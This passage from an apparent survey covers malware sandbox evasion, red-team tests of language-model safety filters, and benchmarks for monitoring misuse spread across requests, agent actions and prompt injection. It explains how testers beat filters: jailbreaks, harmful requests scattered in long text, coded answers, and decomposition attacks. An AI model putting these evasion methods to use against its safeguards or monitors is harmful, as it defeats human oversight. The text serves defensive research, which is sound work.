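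Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. An operator could copy a real person's computer, which would have genuine wear, but would first have to remove the private data while keeping the wear. The copy would also go out of date. The operator could instead start with a fresh machine and simulate months of browsing and installing software. This avoids the privacy problem and is easy to repeat, but the result may not be realistic enough.

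The problem also affects cross-view comparison. If every machine in the laboratory looks unused, a program that checks for signs of use won't attack on any of them, and the comparison will find no difference. Kirat and colleagues had put documents, saved passwords and a browsing history on their machines, which would help against a crude check. A realistic test environment needs believable signs of past use as well as believable hardware, and at least one machine in any comparison has to be convincing enough to trigger the attack.

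The study shows that this form of evasion can work, but it doesn't measure how many malware authors use it. Miramirkhani and colleagues mention recent reports of malware that checked for signs of past use. They notified the sandbox operators several months before publishing.

### How long to watch

Even a convincing sandbox can run a program for only a limited time. For *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) sent a harmless test program to antivirus companies and analysis services, and 32 sandboxes ran it, generally for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Academic studies had run samples for anywhere from 30 seconds to an hour, usually without giving a reason.

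To find out how much a short run misses, the researchers ran about 100,000 newly submitted programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They recorded which parts of each program's code ran and when. About 98% of the code that ran within the 15 minutes had run in the first two. Even among programs that were still running at the end, more than 90% of the code had run in the first minute. These programs kept making requests to the operating system at a steady rate, but mostly by repeating code that had already run.

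Longer observation didn't help a classifier either. Küchler and colleagues took programs that ran for at least five minutes and trained a classifier to recognise the malicious ones from their requests to the operating system. It ranked a random malicious program above a random harmless one about 96.8% of the time using the first minute of data, and 96.5% of the time using five minutes.

Küchler and colleagues concluded that running a program in a sandbox for two minutes is usually enough to observe its behavior, with some allowance for how much the sandbox slows the program down. Running each program for two minutes instead of ten lets an operator examine up to five times as many programs on the same machines. Research on network traffic needs longer runs. An earlier study that they cite ran malware for an hour and found that only 23.6% of the network destinations appeared in the first five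 minutes.

When a sandbox runs each program for a fixed time, malware can evade detection by waiting until that time is up. In this collection, 14% of the malicious programs used the operating system's standard function for pausing, but most of them paused for less than a minute in total. Only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes and 2.3% for more than ten. A sandbox can skip the pause and adjust its clock to match, but only four of the 32 sandboxes did so. Küchler and colleagues estimate that the others would completely miss 2% to 3% of malware because of these pauses.

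A sandbox can skip simple pauses, but a program can also fill the time with real computation, which a sandbox can't easily skip. Kirat and colleagues acknowledged that their physical machines had no defence against either kind of delay.

The 98% figure is a share of the code that ran during the 15 minutes, rather than of the whole program, and a single run typically exposed only 10% to 40% of a program's code. Some of the rest may run only after an event that never happens in a sandbox, so watching for longer would not reveal it. Cohen proved that no procedure can identify every virus by watching it, and watching is also limited in practice because an operator usually sees less than half of what a program could do.

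Küchler and colleagues also excluded 8,402 malicious programs, about a tenth of the total, because they did too little when run. Some were broken or lacked a component they needed, but others may have stopped because they detected the sandbox. The two-minute rule therefore describes malware that runs properly and provides little evidence about the programs best at hiding.

A program may do nothing in a sandbox even when it is not trying to evade it. One family of banking malware in the collection looked for particular programs to inject its code into, found none and stopped. The sandbox's operator gets the same uneventful record as with deliberate evasion, and in both cases the remedy is to make the sandbox look more like the computers that the malware attacks.

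### How common evasion is

Two large studies counted evasive techniques in malware collected over several years. *A Systematical and longitudinal study of evasive behaviors in windows malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 92 techniques and looked for them in 45,375 malicious programs from 2010 to 2019. It found that evasive malware became 12% more prevalent over the decade, which it calls a slight increase, while the techniques changed a great deal.

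Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 evasion techniques and counters each one, so that the program keeps running and the tool can detect any later checks. They found at least one technique in about 30% of the malware from 2016 and in more than 40% of the malware from 2020. The average program used two, and a few used more than ten. Most programs made their checks soon after starting, but some kept checking throughout the run, so a sandbox that passes the first check may still fail a later one.

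These rates are far higher than the 5.3% that BareCloud flagged, partly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Programs | When collected | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirat and colleagues | 110,005 | 2013 | Programs that behaved very differently on a physical machine | 5.3% |
| Galloro and colleagues | 45,375 | 2010–2019 | Programs that used any of 92 techniques | Prevalence up 12% |
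| Maffia and colleagues | 183,340, including harmless ones | Malware trend from 2016 to 2020 | Programs that used any of 53 techniques | About 30%, rising to over 40% |
| Küchler and colleagues | About 100,000, including harmless ones | 2019–2020 | Malicious programs that paused for over three minutes | 3.1% |

A program that checks for a sandbox doesn't always change its behaviour. It may ignore the result, or the check may fail to detect the sandbox. Counting checks therefore overstates how much malware evades sandboxes. Comparing a program's behaviour across several machines avoids this problem, but misses any program that hides its behaviour on all of them.

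The newest programs in these studies date from 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about malware in 2026. Evasion techniques have also shifted, so a tool that looks only for a fixed list of them will miss whatever malware authors adopt next. BareCloud's method doesn't depend on such a list and should stay useful for longer, provided that the physical machine still looks like a victim's.

### Why harmless programs make the same checks

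Signs of evasion do not prove harm, because ordinary software makes many of the same checks as evasive malware. A program may count a computer's processors to decide how to divide its work, or measure the screen to arrange its windows. Game companies use protective software against piracy and tampering, and much of it checks for the same analysis tools that malware authors want to avoid. Maffia and colleagues found four supposedly evasive techniques that were common in harmless programs, and concluded that these could not reliably indicate evasion.

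A single sign may be only weak evidence that a program is malicious. In the study by Küchler and colleagues, the standard pausing function appeared in 14% of malicious programs and 6% of harmless ones, so its presence multiplies the odds that a program is malicious by about 2.3. If 1 in 100 files were malicious, finding the function in a file would raise the probability that it is malicious from 1% to about 2.3%. Stopping early is no better as a warning sign, since among the programs that ran properly, about 83% of the harmless ones and 72% of the malicious ones finished within two minutes.

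BareCloud's test also doesn't show how often the method would flag legitimate software, because both of its groups consisted of malware. It shows only how well the method separates evasive malware from other malware. A harmless copy-protected game designed not to run in a virtual machine could produce a large deviation score.

Some evasive techniques are stronger evidence of harmful intent than others. Galloro and colleagues compared malware with popular Windows programs and found techniques that only the malware used. A detector could give these more weight, although the makers of legitimate protective software might adopt them later. If a program uses any of the other techniques, it is worth running again on a different machine. If it attacks during the second run, the operator has direct evidence of harm and no longer needs to rely on the evasion.

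### What evasion costs the malware author

Any check that makes malware stay inactive in a sandbox can also make it stay inactive on a victim's computer that looks like one. Malware authors once lost very little by avoiding virtual machines, because few people worth attacking used them. Then companies moved their servers onto virtual machines, and malware that avoided them began to miss valuable targets. Maffia and colleagues think this is probably why checks for virtual machines became less common.

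Maffia and colleagues report that about 20% of recent samples checked for a virtual machine and 80% used anti-debugging methods. These are presumably shares of the evasive samples, since only about 40% of all the malware from 2020 used any evasive technique. They suggest that checks for debuggers became more common because more security professionals could reverse-engineer malware. Such checks also lose attackers few victims, because hardly any ordinary users run a debugger.

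Checking for wear and tear falls in between. The classifier built by Miramirkhani and colleagues mistook 10.2% of users' computers for sandboxes, so malware that relied on it would have spared about one victim in ten. The researchers deliberately accepted this. They weighted mistaking a sandbox for a victim's computer ten times as heavily as the opposite error, because a single run in a sandbox can give an antivirus company what it needs to protect all its customers.

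A malware author who gives up 10.2% of potential victims breaks even if staying undetected lets the malware reach about 11% more computers. That increase is small enough that many authors would presumably accept the trade. If a third of potential victims used virtual machines, malware that avoided those machines would have to reach 50% more computers to break even.

Defenders therefore gain most by making sandboxes resemble the victims that malware authors most want to infect. A virtual machine that looks like a busy company server is harder for malware to avoid than one that looks freshly installed, even if both run on the same hardware. This works best against criminals who want as many victims as possible. An attacker interested in only one company loses nothing by sparing everyone else, so a sandbox would have to resemble that company's own computers to trigger the attack.

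## Red-team tests of filters on language models

A commercial language model runs on machines its provider controls, so the provider can read every request and answer, and can cut an answer off partway through. By contrast, investigators can't look inside the server behind a cloaked website, and malware does its damage on someone else's computer.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. Providers therefore add filters. Companies measure how well a filter stops jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which invited testers attack the system, often for prize money.

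### From a written policy to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filter against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The filter starts with a written policy, called a constitution, that lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking.

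A language model without safety training then writes requests for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add machine-generated attacks and harmless requests from contractors. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the policy and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

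These examples are used to train two language models as classifiers. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as it is generated, estimating after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer is cut off. Because this can happen too late, Sharma and colleagues examined the text a user would have seen before the cut-off in a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. That text was already harmful in 1.17% of the attempts.

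To set the thresholds, the researchers first limited how many extra refusals the filter could cause. They then tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from a public collection.

### The first bounty and the public demonstration

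Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top prize was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so the paper's abstract gives the figure as "over 3,000".

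Nobody won the top prize. An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required the full level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a product any company could sell. The bounty therefore shows that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of red-teaming, but not that a usable one can.

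Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with a long series of steps and can't tell which answers are wrong.

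They illustrated this with a simple model of a project with 50 steps. Without a filter, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the filter, their most successful tester would have got a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one otherwise, and a partial answer works half the time. The chance of success at each step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

With the filter, the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰). This supports the focus on universal jailbreaks, but it assumes that one failure ends the project. If the person could try each step a second time with the same chance of success, the chance of completing all 50 would be about 88% without the filter and 7% with it. The filter would reduce the chance of success by a factor of 13 instead of about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative and acknowledge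 that people can recover from errors, so Willison's objection still applies to any project that allows retries.

The researchers then built a less strict version that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. Anthropic reports that 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filter and 4.4% succeeded with it. The filter raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

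In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

An automatic grader helped the participants by telling them whether each answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated the filter. However, the demonstration lasted only a week and ended soon after the successes began.

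### Reading the answer with the request

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further and found that attackers could exploit the separation between the classifiers. Some scattered a harmful request through a long, harmless text, so that the classifier reading the request didn't recognise it. Others used coded answers, like the one about food flavourings, which the second classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request.

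Cunningham and colleagues measured how much such disguises reduce a model's capability by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two of these attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together instead of separately. This also helps with requests scattered in pieces, because the model often has to put the pieces together in its answer. They adapted the existing request classifier to do this without a new training method.

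The designs were compared by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found 13 of these in the two-classifier system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

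### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

To reduce the computation needed for the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, an arrangement called a cascade. Only the second classifier can refuse, so the first can flag many harmless exchanges without itself blocking them. But an attack that the first classifier misses never reaches the stronger one.

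The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one. It processed every exchange and passed on only about a tenth of them, so it accounted for more than three-quarters of the two classifiers' combined compute.

The final version replaces that classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

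When the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic, compute use falls from 43 units to about 5.5. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same polite sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm.

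On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed only about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the larger classifier missed, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. For suspicious exchanges, the final system averages their scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

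| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

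The savings in computation are large and convincing. The drop in the refusal rate is smaller than suggested by the paper's abstract and introduction, which compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade before it.

The evidence on robustness is weaker still, because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first one in the table, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. But the table can't establish that the probe made the filter harder to beat.

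Anthropic also changed the tests for the last two systems. It replaced half of the questions, raised the rewards and stopped charging testers' accounts for each attempt. Testers may make more attempts for each new idea when attempts are free, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per attempt even if the filter had not improved.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half the normal level of detail to count. Nobody in the bounty programme found a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade either. Expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty result depends heavily on who takes part.

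### Long inputs and harmless look-alikes

Google DeepMind faced a harder problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, because such requests closely resemble those of people who defend computer systems and can arrive inside enormous inputs, such as a company's entire codebase. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that read only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

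A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. In an input of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about one part in 9,000, so it barely changes the average. This probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can cause false alarms on long inputs. If one in a million harmless tokens scored above the threshold, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would set off an alarm about 59% of the time. Some probes that used the highest score did flag many long harmless inputs, in one case 82% of them.

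Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for further tests, a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest one. A short harmful passage still stands out, but a single stray token has less effect. They trained this probe only on short inputs. A different probe, trained on long inputs, did slightly better on long inputs but cost 22 times as much to train.

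The table compares the simple and chosen probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test inputs | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless inputs, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
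| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers trained the probes to distinguish attack from defence using harmless requests that looked suspicious, such as questions about past break-ins or requests to check code for weaknesses. Security experts chose and labelled the short examples. Even so, the selected probe wrongly flagged these requests almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests.

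This was partly deliberate. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a suspicious-looking harmless request 2. Most customers would rarely notice the filter, but security professionals would run into it regularly. As Garland argued about detectors of AI-written essays, a low overall false alarm rate can hide a much higher one for a particular group.

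The chosen probe also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages reported for these conversations all fit a test set of just 61, which would mean about 7 false alarms for the probe and 12 for Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's uses the probe to flag the cases with the highest scores and pass those with the lowest, while a language model classifies the uncertain ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error are wide, however, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

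### Training on both sides of each boundary

Astroware AI built its training method around harmless requests that look suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small classifiers that read only requests and have publicly downloadable weights. They cover 29 harmful subjects, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, which the company's policy divides into 2,416 narrow subcategories.

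For each harmful subcategory, Astroware generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. A request for help with arson might have a counterpart about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. A classifier that reacted to the word "accelerant" would get one of the two wrong, so it has to learn from other features of the request. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training and test examples are harmless requests close to the boundary with harmful ones, and another 17% are everyday requests.

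Astroware also kept each pair together when dividing its data. If the harmful request were in the training set and its counterpart in the test set, the classifier might do well on the test just by recognising the topic.

On seven public test sets, the smaller classifier missed 9.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9 out of 100, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open classifier, which has almost nine times as many parameters. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flags that are correct.

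Some of this lead may come from familiarity with the tests, because the biggest gains were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware had modeled the style of its own examples on the training portions of both. On a multilingual test set, the smaller HaloGuard scored 86.1, slightly behind the same competitor's 87.1.

Astroware argues that most of the apparent misses are mistakes in the test sets. It reviewed 1,420 of the classifiers' errors against its own policy and concluded that the official label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels cut the smaller classifier's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are clearly right. For example, one test set had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But Astroware reviewed only cases where its classifier disagreed with the label. Cases where the classifier and the label were both wrong still count as correct,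 so the 3.1% figure is probably too low.

The classifier did much worse in some other languages, wrongly flagging 68.5% of harmless requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. An earlier design had translated only harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and even flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. Astroware then translated both the harmful and the harmless example in each pair, which reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

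Paired examples can teach a classifier to recognise the purpose that a request expresses, but not one that the sender keeps hidden.

### What a red-team test can establish

A test with a fixed set of attacks measures how well a filter handles those attacks and others like them. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a filter. Researchers can make it harder by holding back some kinds of attack from training, as Sharma and colleagues did with 5,681 of their automated attempts. But a fixed test doesn't include an attacker who learns from a failure and tries something else.

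Google's chosen probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks but 42.5% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. These attacks weren't fully adaptive, because the model wrote each one in a single try, without feedback on whether the probe had caught it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Published defences have often scored far worse once testers could adapt to them.

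HaloGuard's published scores all come from fixed test sets. Astroware plans a weekly cycle of four days of attacks by testers and three days of retraining the classifier on the attacks that succeed, but it has not yet published results. Adaptive tests matter particularly here because the weights are public, so an attacker can try any number of disguises on a private copy without risking the loss of an account.

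The strongest human tests all concern a narrow domain. Few ordinary users ask anything close to a question about making nerve agents, so a filter can be strict about the subject and still affect very few people. This is harder with a broader policy. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone. Cunningham and colleagues later achieved far lower refusal rates in the same broad weapons domain, so a broader policy need not block as many harmless requests. But fraud and hacking overlap much more with ordinary requests, so success against weapons questions is weak evidence that filters would work as well there.

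*Constitutional adapters* (2026) instead uses small additions to a model to steer it away from harmful behaviour without ending the conversation. It notes that general-purpose safeguards of this kind have been hard to make robust against attackers.

Red-teaming also covers only a limited amount of effort. If testers find nothing in n hours, and successes occur at random at a constant rate, then the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n per hour at the 95% confidence level. For the 1,736 hours spent testing Anthropic's final system, this upper limit is one universal jailbreak every 579 hours. At that rate, a thousand people trying for two hours each would find about three or four. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out one this high, and the impossibility results discussed earlier give no reason to expect the rate ever to reach zero.

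The hours also aren't all equal, because a skilled tester with automated tools may achieve more in a day than a hundred beginners. Someone who badly wants a weapon may also persist for longer than a tester seeking the top reward of $35,000 in the later tests. But real attackers have no grader to tell them when they have succeeded, and they risk losing their accounts with every failed attempt. They can reuse or share a successful jailbreak, but if the provider notices it and retrains the filter, they have to start again.

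A test should cover the whole service as well as the classifier. One participant in Anthropic's first bounty initially seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked correctly. A programming error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered. Cunningham and colleagues also found software faults that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend end-to-end testing.

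These tests all measure whether a filter can recognise harm within a single request, exchange or conversation, not how well it handles a harmful task spread over many conversations.

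## Benchmarks for misuse spread over many requests

A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that are harmless on their own. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A filter that judges each request alone has little evidence of harm, because many people send similar requests for ordinary reasons. Far fewer people need the whole set, so the evidence comes from seeing the requests together.

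The sender hides the purpose of the request, but the request looks the same to every viewer, so inspecting it under another identity would reveal nothing new. The provider can learn more only by finding the sender's other requests.

### How much help a guarded model gives

Brown and colleagues built their benchmark around an adversary with two AI models. One is a weak model without safeguards that runs on the adversary's own computer, and the other is a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The adversary mentions the harmful goal only to the weak model and sends the strong one questions that look innocent. The defender is the strong model's provider, which can link a user's requests to one account and wants to block harmful users without disrupting others.

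The benchmark measures what the adversary gains from the strong model:

uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help − share the weak model completes alone.

If the weak model can already do the tasks, there is almost no uplift to measure. Most of the models Brown and colleagues tested scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, an older benchmark, so a stronger model could have added at most 20 percentage points. A benchmark also needs tasks that a guarded model refuses. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, another common benchmark, so WMDP can't show whether a defence stops anything the provider wants stopped.

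The researchers had a language model write thousands of candidate questions and kept 4,042 on which several strong models that were willing to answer agreed. A safety-trained model refused 1,227 of these. After removing the questions that weak models could answer, the researchers had only 50 biology questions left, and they made another 15 on cybersecurity. They treated the answer the models agreed on as correct, so some of the official answers may be mistakes the models share.

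When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, while dividing the task raised it to 50.6%. Dividing the task had no such advantage against models that refused less. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%, and dividing the task reached 82.0%.

The 50.6% score overstates GPT-5's contribution, because guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions. The weak model scored between 28% and 33% when it answered the smaller questions itself, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points.

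The uplift can also disappear when the adversary's own model is better. With Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that anyone can download, GPT-5 added nothing and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points. The uplift stayed large with some other downloadable models, partly because those models refused many of the questions. Even perfect monitoring by a provider can prevent only harm that depends on its model.

### Judging users instead of requests

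To test detection, Brown and colleagues mixed the pieces of refused questions with pieces of WMDP questions, which they treated as harmless because models with safeguards answer them. Both sets cover similar technical subjects, so telling them apart is probably harder than telling an adversary from an ordinary customer.

The stateful detector keeps up to 30 of each user's requests, selecting those that a single-request classifier scored as most suspicious. A language model then judges them together. A simpler version that kept the most recent requests failed when harmless requests pushed the suspicious ones out of its memory.

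Each ranking score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta, and Llama 3 70B is a larger general-purpose model.

| Detector | Single requests | A user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as published | 60% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on examples of the attack | 76% | 79% |
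| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 86% |

Linking requests improved the general-purpose model's score by 15 points and the specialised classifier's by only 3. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being better at learning from what it reads. This suggests that a provider can't get most of the benefit by giving longer records to an existing small filter.

The effect on false alarms is harder to judge. When one request in 1,000 was harmful and the threshold caught 90% of harmful cases, 0.3% of the single-request detector's alarms were correct, compared with 13.9% of the stateful detector's. The paper calls the remaining 99.7% and 86.1% false positive rates, but they are the shares of alarms that were wrong.

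The two figures also measure different things. One detector flags requests, so adding harmless requests automatically worsens its figure, while the other flags users. Even with the stateful detector, about six in seven alarms were false.

### Watching what an agent does

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so a monitor has more to examine than a list of questions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) collects about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. It combines two threats that researchers had mostly studied separately. These are decomposition attacks, where the user is the adversary, and prompt injection, where the agent obeys a harmful instruction in something it reads, such as an email.

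Each threat has harmless transcripts for comparison. The main decomposition set contains 582 harmful tasks and 583 ordinary tasks with several steps. All 2,828 injection transcripts contain the malicious instruction, but the 947 in which the agent ignores it count as harmless. The closest matches are 1,644 "refusal twins", which copy a harmful transcript up to a certain point, after which the agent refuses to continue.

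Pramod and colleagues also marked a harm window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to a harmful action until it carries out the final harmful goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first alarm falls inside this window. The four monitors in the table all used the same language model, Gemma 4. For the timing columns, monitors could have a false positive rate of up to 10%.

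| What the monitor judged | Divided tasks: ranking score | Divided tasks: alarm in the window | Injection: ranking score | Injection: alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 90.4% | 33.4% | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96.0% | 16.6% | 52.1% | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, read with the whole conversation | 95.2% | 43.3% | 98.5% | 94.9% |
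| Quotes that another model call picked from the conversation | 95.3% | 49.5% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

Asking the monitor about the agent's action instead of the conversation's purpose lowered its score by less than one point on divided tasks and raised it by 46 points on injection. Every injection transcript contains an alarming instruction, so a monitor that judges the text reacts to it whether or not the agent obeys. Nine monitor prompts from an earlier study of decomposition attacks failed in the same way, scoring between 50% and 59% on injection.

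The monitor that read one message at a time did surprisingly well on divided tasks, and reading the whole conversation added only about five points. This is consistent with the much lower scores Brown and colleagues reported for single requests, because many of the divided tasks included harmful steps. In 312 of the 512 main transcripts with a marked harm window, the agent had already committed to something concretely harmful before it reached the final goal. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much conversation history helps when every step is harmless.

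### Alarms that come too early

On divided tasks, even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window only about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers picked each threshold using the same transcripts they scored. Fixing thresholds in advance lowered scores by about 12 points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often raised over preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had appeared yet. An early alarm is a serious fault if it automatically stops an agent mid-task, but much less serious if it only sends an account to a human reviewer, since the user in these transcripts really was an adversary.

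Monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of the refusal twins on most models, even though the agent had refused before doing any harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, but a refused harmful request is still useful evidence about the sender for a provider that tracks accounts over time.

One Gemma model wrote all the agents' new messages and simulated the tool results that followed, so the benchmark lacks the variety of real tools and agents. Using Qwen3.6 as the monitor gave similar results, which makes it less likely that Gemma was just recognising its own writing. Language models also marked where harm began in the divided tasks, and two different models chose the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts. The researchers add that good scores are not evidence of robustness to someone deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

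The formal definitions cover tasks divided among several agents, but each transcript follows only one agent through one conversation. The benchmark therefore tests how well a monitor reads one long record, without requiring it to gather the pieces of a task from separate records.

### Linking separate conversations

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested detection across conversations. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model notes which of these components the assistant's answers supplied, and the system adds them to the user's record. It raises an alarm when the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. The system does not consider the user's stated reasons, because anyone can invent a good one.

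Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session alone and with one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions. They reported their results on 336 test cases as percentages. These exactly fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless cases, so the counts below assume that split.

| Detector | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 |
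| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 |

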